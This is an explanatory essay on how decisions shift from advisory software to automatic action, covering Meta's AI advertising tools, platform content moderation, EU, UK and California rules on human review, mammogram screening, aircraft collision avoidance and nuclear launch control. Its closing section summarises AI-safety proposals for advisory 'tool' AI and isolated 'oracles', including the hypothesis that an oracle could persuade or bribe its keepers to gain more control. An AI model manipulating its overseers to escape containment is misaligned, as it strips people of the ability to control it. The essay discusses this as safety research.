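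*The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Meta aimed to automate advertising fully by the end of 2026, so that a business would only have to enter a goal and a payment card. Media buyers interviewed for Marketing Brew's *How Meta's AI push is changing ad creation* (2026) thought this was much further off. One agency head said that most of his clients worried about the legal risks of AI-generated images. In June 2026 Meta announced an "end-to-end" set of tools. *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (Hale, 2026) says that advertisers need only provide context and guidance. By October 2026 Meta could automate most of the process, but many advertisers still made their own material and tried to keep Meta from altering it.

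Some advertisers complain that they have to keep searching for features that Meta has switched on. A media director at the agency Deutsch compared it to Whac-A-Mole. Meta told Marketing Brew that since March 2026 it had saved advertisers' opt-outs from automated creative changes, instead of switching the changes back on for the next campaign.

That October, Meta notified advertisers of another default. From the 28th, people who tapped on an existing advertisement might see product details inside Facebook or Instagram before reaching the advertiser's website, unless the advertiser opted out. Rijo (2026), in *Meta will turn on product browsing in existing ads on October 28*, reports that Meta justified the change with an experiment on about 117,700 advertisers, in which conversions rose by an average of 3%. The sample is large, but the average could rise even if many advertisers lost conversions.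 If three-quarters had gained 6% and the rest had lost 6%, the average would also have been 3%, with more than 29,000 businesses worse off.

Meta's advertising revenue grew by 22% to $196 billion in 2025, according to Bizcommunity's *Warc* (2026), and by 26% in the latest quarter reported by October 2026. The quarterly rise came more from higher prices than from additional advertisements (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*). Prices may have risen because the advertisements work better, because advertisers have few alternatives, or both, so the figures don't show whether automation is good value.

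Bookshop.org, an online bookseller, discovered that Meta's AI had added an illustration to an advertisement that its staff had designed. An account update had opted the company into the feature. Bookshop.org then turned off all of Meta's AI advertising features. The trade magazine Adweek reported that Meta's contract terms, set to take effect on 30 October 2026, make advertisers "solely responsible" for what its AI creates or changes in their advertisements, including through features that Meta switches on. Rijo could not check the quoted wording against Meta's preview of the terms. Meta treats continued use after the notice as acceptance, so advertisers don't have to sign anything.

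## Content moderation since 2007: from flags for moderators to automatic removal

Platforms that sell advertising also have to decide which posts, pictures and videos to take down. At first they relied mostly on users to flag posts, which moderators then checked against the rules. Software later began flagging posts too. As late as March 2020, YouTube said that its software normally found potentially harmful videos and sent them to human reviewers. Software that only flags posts is advisory, but platforms had much earlier let software act on its own when it found copies of files that someone had already judged.

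### Known files and new posts

YouTube introduced the system now called Content ID in October 2007 to find copyrighted material. A rights holder, such as a film studio or record company, supplies a reference copy, and the software compares new uploads with it. The rights holder chooses in advance whether YouTube will block a matching video, leave it up and pay them from the advertising income, or only report how many people watch it.

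PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed in 2009 with the computer scientist Hany Farid, looks for known images of child sexual abuse. It reduces each picture to a list of numbers that changes little if somebody resizes or recolours the picture. Let $h(x)$ be the list for a new picture and $h(k)$ the list for a known one. The software reports a match if the distance $d$ between them is small enough:

$$d\big(h(x), h(k)\big) \le \tau$$

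A larger $\tau$ catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures.

With both tools, people make a judgement once and software applies it to every copy. That is a good basis for automatic removal, although the same film clip may infringe copyright in one video and be a lawful quotation in another. Matching also can't find anything new, such as a threat somebody has just typed.

For new material, platforms use classifiers, which are statistical models trained on posts that people have already labelled. They score each new post by predicting how likely it is to break a rule.

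### Two thresholds

A platform can remove posts that score above one threshold at once and send those above a lower one to a moderator.

The best place for the higher threshold depends partly on how long moderators take. In a simple model, a post breaks the rules with probability $p$. Removing an innocent post does harm $F$, and a post that breaks the rules does harm $d$ for every hour it stays up. A moderator will reach the post in $t$ hours and judge it correctly. Removing it now does an average harm of $(1-p)F$, while waiting does $p\,d\,t$, so immediate removal is better if

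$$p > \frac{F}{F + d\,t}$$

Suppose $F$ is 9 and $d$ is 1. If moderators take one hour, the software should remove only posts that are at least 90% likely to break the rules. If they take nine hours, the threshold falls to 50%. A platform that loses moderators therefore has a reason to let software remove posts that are much less likely to break the rules, even though the software has not improved. The model leaves out moderators' wages and mistakes, as well as wrongly removed posts that are restored on appeal.

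### Christchurch and the one-hour rule

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Facebook's classifiers missed the broadcast. Facebook later said that fewer than 200 people had watched it live and none had reported it while it was running. The first report came 12 minutes after it ended.

Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the 2019 Christchurch attack video in the first 24 hours, and its software blocked more than 1.2 million of them during upload. At 30 seconds a copy, moderators would have needed 12,500 hours to review all 1.5 million. Automatic matching against known copies made the response possible, but some users evaded it by editing the video or filming a screen that was playing it. Facebook counted more than 800 visually distinct versions.

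YouTube faced a similar flood. Its product chief, Neal Mohan, told *The Washington Post* that YouTube had stopped waiting for human review and let its software remove suspected copies immediately. He accepted that this would produce more mistakes.

The European Union later set a deadline for removing terrorist content in Regulation 2021/784, which has applied since June 2022. When a national authority orders a platform to remove a terrorist post, the platform must do so within an hour of receiving the order, at any time of day. The rule doesn't require platforms to find and judge every terrorist post within an hour of its upload.

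Because an authority has already judged the post, the platform mainly has to carry out the order. Even so, keeping somebody on duty around the clock is expensive for a small forum. Authorities must give a platform 12 hours' notice of the procedures before sending it a first order. The regulation doesn't require platforms to use automated tools, but those that do must have safeguards such as human oversight.

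### When the moderators went home

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, YouTube and Facebook sent most of their moderators home. This created a natural experiment, because the amount of human review changed for reasons outside researchers' control.

With fewer reviewers during Covid-19, YouTube chose to let software remove many videos without human review, although this meant removing more that broke no rules. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes the alternative, which was to remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check and leave more harmful videos online.

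The table compares the quarter before the new arrangement, the first full quarter under it, and a quarter two years after moderators began to return. Removals for 2020 come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020), and the number of appeals comes from MyJoyOnline. Google (2022) published the figures for 2022. The percentages of removals are calculated from these numbers and YouTube's reinstatement rates.

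| YouTube videos | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | July–September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 5.6 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 | 271,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| Appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% | 11% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.5% |

Creators appealed about the same share of removals as before, but won half of their appeals, twice the earlier rate. The software was clearly making more mistakes, though these figures can't show how many. Creators probably appealed the removals they thought were wrong, so half of all removals were not necessarily mistakes. But many creators may not have bothered to appeal, because they had less to lose by letting a wrong removal stand. YouTube normally issues a strike for a violation and closes a channel after three strikes within 90 days,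 but for removals without human review, it issued strikes only when it was very confident.

YouTube also deliberately accepted lower accuracy from the software in violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those areas more than tripled. The experiment therefore compares human review with software that YouTube had set to remove too much, and a more cautious setting would have produced fewer wrong removals.

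Other things changed in the same months:

- The first quarter of 2020 was a low starting point. YouTube had removed almost 9 million videos in the second quarter of 2019, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020), so the rise over a year was only about 27%.
- YouTube was enforcing rules on coronavirus misinformation, such as videos that discouraged people from seeking medical treatment.
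- People used the site differently. A log of changes from YouTube (2021) mentions a surge in Premieres, which are scheduled first showings of videos.
- In June 2020, YouTube changed its appeal count to leave out appeals against other actions, such as age restrictions.
- Creators have 30 days to appeal, so some appeals and reinstatements belong to removals from the previous quarter, as Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* explains.

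Facebook removed less content in some of the most sensitive categories. Gizmodo reported in *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) that the company took action on 911,000 posts about suicide and self-injury in the second quarter, down from 1.7 million in the first. Moderators could not review such graphic material at home. Rosen wrote in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (2020) that many reviewers had since resumed work from home and a smaller number had returned to the office.

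Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020) shows that removals then recovered. On Instagram, the number of suicide and self-injury posts acted on rose from 277,400 in the second quarter to 1.3 million in the third, and the number for child nudity and sexual exploitation rose from 481,000 to 1.0 million. These increases suggest that the absence of reviewers had greatly reduced removals.

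But staffing was not the only cause. Facebook's suicide and self-injury figure had already dropped from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, when moderators were at work for most of the quarter. Instagram's removals of hate speech doubled in the third quarter partly because Facebook had improved its detection software.

Facebook can't supply a reversal rate to compare with YouTube's. It told reporters that appeals had fallen "because we couldn't always offer them" (*Press Call Transcript*, 2020). Users could still say they disagreed with a decision, but often nobody was available to review it.

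Automation adopted under pressure is not always permanent. In September 2020, Mohan told the *Financial Times* that YouTube was bringing back more human reviewers. He said machines could not be as precise as people, especially on hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. After about six months of the automated arrangement, YouTube restored human review for the harder cases once people were available, although it could have saved on wages by keeping the arrangement.

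### A billion decisions in 100 days

Before 2023, outsiders had to rely mainly on totals like these, which the companies chose and counted themselves. The EU's Digital Services Act then required platforms to submit each decision and the reasons for it to a public database. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls this revolutionary compared with earlier transparency reports, because researchers had seen little of individual decisions.

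Platforms submitted 1.49 billion of these statements in the first 100 days, starting on 25 September 2023, according to *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023). Eight social media platforms submitted 353 million of them, or about 3.5 million a day. Software made most of the social media decisions in the early months, although X, formerly Twitter, reported making all of its decisions by hand.

*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) explains that each statement records whether software found the post and separately labels the decision "not automated", "partially automated" or "fully automated". The separation is useful because companies often advertise how much their software finds. For example, Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reported that software had found 95% of the removed videos, but that figure doesn't show how many of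 the removals software decided.

The label "partially automated" covers both careful review and reflexive approval. Each restriction counts as one decision, whether it removes a video or only makes it harder to find, so a platform that automatically restricts millions of spam comments can have a very high automated share even if people decide every difficult case. The database covers only restrictions, so it leaves out posts that software examined and wrongly left up.

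### Meta's reversal of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta (formerly Facebook), announced that the company would reduce automated removal. For less serious violations, Meta would wait for a user to report the post. It would also require "much higher confidence" before its filters removed anything, as quoted in Tech Policy Press's *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*.

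Meta's stated reason was mistakes. In December 2024 it was removing millions of posts a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals might be wrong. In the United States, it then turned off systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal (Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025)). By the end of March it had halved the number of mistakes there, and by August it claimed to have cut them by more than 75% (Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025)).

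A platform can make fewer mistakes simply by removing fewer posts. If it goes from 1,000 removals with 150 mistakes to 500 with 75, it has halved its mistakes, but 15% of its removals are still wrong. The digital rights group SMEX argued that Meta's figures improved partly because the company was looking for fewer violations. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reports 3.4 million removals for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. Meta had also relaxed its rules on hate speech, which would have reduced removals even with the same software.

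A better measure is precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's first global figures, which were above 90% for Facebook and above 87% for Instagram. By the end of June 2026, precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). That is somewhat better than the December 2024 estimate, but the improvement is much smaller than a 75% cut suggests.

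At Meta's scale, an error rate of one in ten still means many wrong removals. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, together roughly 570,000 a day.

Precision also doesn't account for harmful posts that stay up. Meta tracks those by prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to posts that break its rules. For violent and graphic posts on Facebook, prevalence rose from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes parts of this rise to its efforts to avoid mistakes, a change in how reviewers label samples, and world events. These causes are hard to separate, and Meta has since begun using AI to help measure prevalence as well (Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026)).

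### Language models in the review queue

Meta's January 2025 reversal reduced automatic removal but did not commit the company to keeping its moderators. Around the same time, Meta began using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to take posts out of the review queue when the company was highly confident that they broke no rule. This saved moderators time, but they would no longer see a harmful post through that queue if a model had wrongly cleared it.

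TikTok was cutting moderation jobs too. In July 2025 members of its Berlin moderation team of about 150 people went on strike over plans to replace them with AI and outside contractors. In August TikTok put several hundred British jobs at risk. The company said automation already removed more than 85% of the posts taken down for breaking its rules. But it also planned to move some of the British work to other European offices and outside firms, so AI did not directly replace every lost job.

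In March 2026, Meta announced in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it would introduce more advanced AI over several years and rely less on the outside companies that employ many of its moderators. The AI would cover languages spoken by 98% of people online. Meta reported that in early tests on sexual solicitation, the AI found twice as many violations as review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The company promised to switch to "AI-first enforcement" only where the technology had consistently beaten existing systems in all of its tests. People would still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

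By June 2026, language models were handling about half of the requests that would have gone to Meta's human reviewers, and the company planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* cites these figures from the *Financial Times*, which expected the change to save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed that cost was the motive and said its models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

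Those numbers come from Meta's own tests. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that Meta has not explained what counted as a mistake or which languages it tested, and that nobody has independently verified the results. *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by Oversight Board chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, had asked for that kind of detail in March. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Its chairs welcomed the possible benefits, including sparing people from horrific material, but wanted Meta to publish how the models performed in different cultures and conflict zones.

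Even if the models do make 13% fewer mistakes per decision, the total number of mistakes could rise if their lower cost leads Meta to make more decisions. For example, if people make 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, the models would make 87 in 1,000 decisions but about 104 in 1,200.

The models also learned from moderators' past decisions. YouTube wrote in 2020 that it needed human review to train its software and make it more accurate. If Meta sends people only a tenth of the cases, it will have far fewer new decisions to use in correcting its models as slang and tactics change, unless it pays people to label posts for that purpose.

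In November 2026 Meta employees told *The Guardian* that the change had been a mess. They described "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff, and software that misread context, particularly in languages other than English. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, adds that one employee tried to contact certain teams and found they no longer existed. The employees spoke anonymously and may have feared for their jobs, but they could see failures that would not show up in an average across all posts.

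They also said that users now found it much harder to reach someone who could reverse a wrong decision. EU law gives users a right to an appeal that is not decided by software alone, and in June the Oversight Board had recommended human review for difficult cases involving disabled accounts. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, documented 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026. These are the cases that came to its attention, and they don't prove that Meta was wrong or that AI was responsible. Across all the platforms it monitors, the group knew of 296 cases in which users had appealed. It could document a reply in only 98 of them, and could not tell whether a person had written those replies.

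## Laws and fields that keep a person in the decision

Four industries chosen because they automated can't show how often fields that use advisory systems go on to automate. If 100 fields adopted advisory systems and 20 later let the systems act on their own, a study of only those 20 would put the rate at 100% instead of 20%. Nobody seems to have a full list of fields that use advisory systems, so the true rate is unknown.

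Fields where a person still decides can't show how often advisory systems come to act on their own, and neither can fields where the systems took over, because both groups are chosen by their outcome. But fields where a person still decides can suggest what holds automation back, such as liability, safety certification, a small number of cases, a long decision window, or rivals who would gain nothing by going faster. Laws that require a person to decide show what happens to such a rule once automation becomes cheaper than complying with it.

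### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

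The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a company can have an employee click "accept" on whatever the software recommends and then claim that a person decided. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), narrowed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay loans.

In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender turned down a woman after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued, in effect, that its system was advisory, because it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

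The CJEU rejected that argument. A German court had found that when a score was too low, banks refused the loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, SCHUFA and the bank could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the applicant because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it had never seen the calculation.

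The judgment leaves open how closely a lender must follow the score. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 low scorers is probably covered, but one that refuses 70 is a harder case. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the bank's staff are careless, since an accurate score would also produce one. The court avoided this problem by looking at the score's effect on the applicant instead of the reviewer's diligence.

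Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains. But enforcement was slow. The woman complained in October 2018, the regional data protection authority rejected her complaint in 2020, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. Even then, the case went back to the German court to decide whether national law provided an exemption, according to the law firm Michalsons.

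### Britain's right of challenge

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its limits on automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22, with full effect from 5 February 2026. Companies may now automate most significant decisions without relying on one of the old exceptions. Tighter limits remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

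In return, a company must tell people about the decision, let them comment on and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, calls this a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

Reviewing only the decisions people challenge can take far less time than reviewing every decision. If an employer gets 50,000 job applications and a proper review takes three minutes, reviewing them all takes 2,500 hours. If software rejects most of the applicants and 500 people challenge the result, reviewing their cases takes 25 hours, or perhaps 100 if challenges need more care. The saving depends on most rejected applicants not complaining, whether or not the software was right about them.

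The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Under the ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), human involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer understands the system, considers the relevant data, has the authority to change the outcome, and reviews every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count either. But if a time clock flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the records before deciding to issue a warning, the manager's review counts.

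With Parliament's approval, ministers can change this test through regulations declaring that a particular arrangement does or does not involve a person meaningfully. The Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if someone has an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them, even if nobody ever uses it.

The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired* and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions. Most thought their tools only supported human decisions, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson's *Algorithms in the hiring room*. The employers had volunteered, so the findings can't show how common the problem is, although employers with something to hide were presumably less likely to volunteer. The ICO also wrote to 16 organisations that it believed were automating recruitment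 decisions, and National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools* reports that they promised to improve. The ICO relied on persuasion in these cases, so they show little about how it would treat an employer that refused.

### The EU's proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22, the EU's own rule on automated decisions, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the article would list the conditions under which companies may automate decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. A company could also claim that a contract made automation necessary even if its staff could have made the same decision.

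*The data omnibus*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, calls this "minor flexing". EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argues that this turns a prohibition into a permission with conditions. The change could matter a lot to a small lender. If the lender receives 50 applications a day, a few employees could easily decide them, so on a strict reading of the present law it can't call automation necessary, but under the proposal it could.

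The proposal is not yet law. EU governments agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* notes that the European Parliament still had to adopt its own position before it and the governments could negotiate a final text.

### The AI Act's oversight duty

The EU's AI Act regulates how developers build a system. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee "high-risk" systems effectively, including many of those used in hiring and lending. Depending on the risk, the people in charge must be able to:

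- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system.

The organisation using the system must assign human oversight to people with suitable training and authority. But Article 14 doesn't generally require them to approve each decision, so supervised execution can satisfy it. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

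Nobody has had to comply with these duties yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 (Mondaq, *Digital Omnibus On AI*, 2026), but Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them. InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products as a safety component.

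The official reason was that the necessary standards and guidance weren't ready. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered the change through Parliament, also presented it as a way to cut bureaucracy. 24 часа's *Изкуствен интелект* reports that she told entrepreneurs and engineers the EU was pressing "pause" on the Act.

Under the amendment, an AI feature in a product also no longer falls automatically under the high-risk rules if the feature only assists the user and its failure would not endanger health or safety. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep a feature advisory, or at least to describe it that way.

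### Human review on appeal

In content moderation, EU law requires human involvement mainly after the software has acted. The Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain about a removal, free of charge. Platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not by automated means alone. If a platform removes a million posts automatically and users appeal 3% of the removals, qualified staff must supervise 30,000 decisions. Even then, "supervision" might mean that one employee oversees software that drafts all the answers.

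In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users explain their appeals or attach evidence. Meta denied breaking the law. The Commission could check for these options by looking at the appeal form, but it would need evidence from inside the company to find out whether anyone reads the appeals properly.

### California's law on dismissals

California's "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, will apply from July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, employers may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the result, and the employer must tell the worker in writing that software was the main basis for the decision. The law doesn't define "primarily".

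Newsom had vetoed a 2025 version that he called "overly broad", as Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*. That bill also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The human check also became weaker during 2026. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a draft required an "independent investigation" whenever software helped an employer decide to dismiss someone. The final law requires only corroboration, and the reviewer may use the same data as the software.

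Suppose a faulty scanner misses half the parcels a warehouse worker packs, so the software reports low productivity. A manager who opens the scanner records finds the same low count and confirms the result without discovering the fault. An independent investigation would probably have included a conversation with the worker's supervisor.

State officials can impose a penalty of $500 per violation. If a proper review costs $60, skipping it saves money unless officials penalise more than 12% of violations. Public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, which would make skipping reviews riskier. The law gives workers no separate right to sue. Once enforcers show that an employer used an automated system for a dismissal, the employer must prove that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

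Another new California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

### Reading mammograms

In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram because one may miss a cancer that the other sees. Screening finds cancer in only about five or six women per thousand, so most of this work is confirming that women don't have cancer. Radiologists are also in short supply, which makes the second reading an obvious task to automate.

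In the ScreenTrustCAD trial in Stockholm, two radiologists and an AI system all read the mammograms of 55,581 women. One radiologist together with the AI found 261 cancers, the two radiologists found 250, and the AI alone found 246. Radiologists discussed the flagged mammograms before calling anyone back, so even for the "AI alone" result, people decided which women needed more tests.

The larger MASAI trial, also in Sweden, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to a system in which AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. In the AI group, one radiologist read mammograms that scored 9 or below and two read those that scored 10, and the radiologists could see the AI's findings. This group needed 44% fewer readings, and its cancer detection rate was 6.4 per thousand women, compared with 5.0 under double reading.

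Some cancers found by screening would never have harmed the patient, so finding more of them isn't always an improvement. A better test is how many cancers appear between screenings, since these include the ones that screening missed. In the MASAI trial, there were 1.55 such cancers per thousand women screened with AI and 1.76 per thousand screened without it. The trial was designed to show that AI was no worse on this measure, and it did.

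In both trials at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. Researchers in Córdoba, Spain, designed a trial called AITIC to let software clear the lowest-risk mammograms without a radiologist. No national screening programme appears to have made that routine. Software can be certified to work alone, however. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for software that reports on healthy chest X-rays by itself.

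An invented example shows why a screening programme might keep its last human reader. Suppose software puts 60,000 of 100,000 mammograms in its lowest-risk group, and a radiologist reading that group would find six of the 12 cancers in it. At 2 dollars a reading, the programme would spend 120,000 dollars, or 20,000 dollars per cancer found, which many health services would consider worth paying. With better software, the radiologist might find only one cancer, at a cost of 120,000 dollars.

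There is also time for a person to decide, because a woman can wait days for her mammogram result. A public screening programme doesn't lose patients to a faster rival, and a hospital that let software clear a mammogram alone would probably find a missed cancer harder to defend in court. The shortage of radiologists adds pressure to automate, but so far it has mostly threatened the second reader's job.

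### Collision avoidance in aircraft

Pilots have far less time. TCAS, the collision warning system described earlier, typically issues its instruction to climb or descend 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest to each other, and the crew should start responding within about five seconds. Large airliners in the United States had to carry the system by the end of 1993. For years, crews switched off the autopilot and flew the manoeuvre by hand.

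Pilots lost much of their discretion over how to respond to TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, before the autopilot took over the flying. After the Überlingen collision in 2002, the UN's aviation agency clarified that pilots should follow a TCAS instruction even if an air traffic controller told them to do the opposite, unless following it would itself endanger the aircraft. Pilots still moved the controls, but they were mostly carrying out a decision the computer had made. In 2009, European regulators certified Airbus's version for the A380, in which the autopilot follows the instruction, and Airbus later offered it on other models.

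Pilots kept flying these manoeuvres by hand for more than 15 years despite the short time available, partly because a manufacturer seeking certification had to show that linking the warning system to the autopilot would not create new dangers. Airlines also had little money to gain from automation. Serious warnings are rare on any one flight, two pilots are already in the cockpit, and passengers don't choose an airline for the way it flies these manoeuvres.

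The case for automation is based on pilots' mistakes, which the Eurocontrol study found to be common. The small number of cases may have protected the pilots' role at first, but it also gave them little practice. As a result, the system acts while pilots supervise, and they have only a few seconds to intervene.

### Nuclear weapons

A missile launched from another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine can take less than half that. Once the military has detected an attack and briefed the president, he or she may have only a few minutes to decide whether to launch weapons that the attack might destroy. The governments that have spoken most clearly about this decision say that a person will make it, even though on speed alone it looks like a strong candidate for automation.

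The United States committed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political statements, and a later government can abandon them without breaking a treaty.

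The Soviet Union came closer to automation with Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a system built to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. According to most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to take the last step, but outsiders know little about how the system works today.

The main reason to keep a person in nuclear launch decisions is the harm a false alarm could cause. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve many more and correctly reported a malfunction. There are also few cases to process, since no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

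Military rivalry pushes countries to respond faster, but submarines reduce this pressure. If the weapons on a country's submarines would survive an attack, its leaders can wait to find out whether the attack is real. Trading halts give traders time in a similar way, as does Britain's four-day payment delay for bank staff.

Outsiders have almost no way to verify a government's promise to keep a person in the decision to launch nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, let inspectors count warheads and missiles but not examine command software. It expired in February 2026. Satellites can detect a new missile silo, but not a software change that lets a warning system order a launch. Governments also have a strong reason to refuse software inspections, because an enemy who understood their command systems would know better how to disable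 them.

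## The proposal of AI that only advises, 2012 to 2025

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) contains the best-known proposal to keep very capable AI advisory. It explains why GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky helped to run, did not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute, a small research charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. The institute expected such an AI to pursue some goal relentlessly, so it wanted to find one that would be safe. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument that the goal was safe. He preferred an AI with no overriding goal, which he called a tool.

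His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver free to ignore it. In his proposal, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. The tool then summarises the result for a person, with the likely consequences and the alternatives, whereas the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can build a tool by leaving out the execution.

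Developers who remove the execution step from an AI system can also restore it. Karnofsky noted that some software had an "agent mode", such as IBM's Watson when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He also assumed that programmers could find the point where calculation ends and execution begins, which was true of nearly all software in 2012. Today's large models are trained rather than written line by line, and nobody can point to a line of code that separates weighing the options from choosing one. But a language model only produces text, and another program has to run any command in that text, so developers can still separate advice from action by leaving that program out.

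Karnofsky accepted that tools might come to do somewhat more on their own. A tool would normally ask before collecting more data, but people could let it skip the review of particular steps once those steps had proved reliable. He also accepted that somebody might build an agent to get ahead of rivals. He did not expect tools to win such a race by themselves, and thought the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

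### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The same year, *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined the "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. Unlike Karnofsky's tool, which had no aims to restrain, an oracle might well have aims, and its developers would isolate it in case those aims were bad. Even a perfectly isolated oracle could affect the world through its answers. A skilled one might persuade or bribe its keepers to give it more control, or give advice with effects they did not foresee.

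One proposed remedy is to reward the oracle only for answers that nobody reads. Developers could hide 1 answer in 100, chosen at random, and later score it against what happened. The hidden answers can't influence anyone, so the oracle earns no reward by manipulating the people who read the other 99. This works for questions such as "What will wheat cost next month?" but not for "How should we cure this disease?", because nobody tries out a hidden cure and so there is no result to compare it with.

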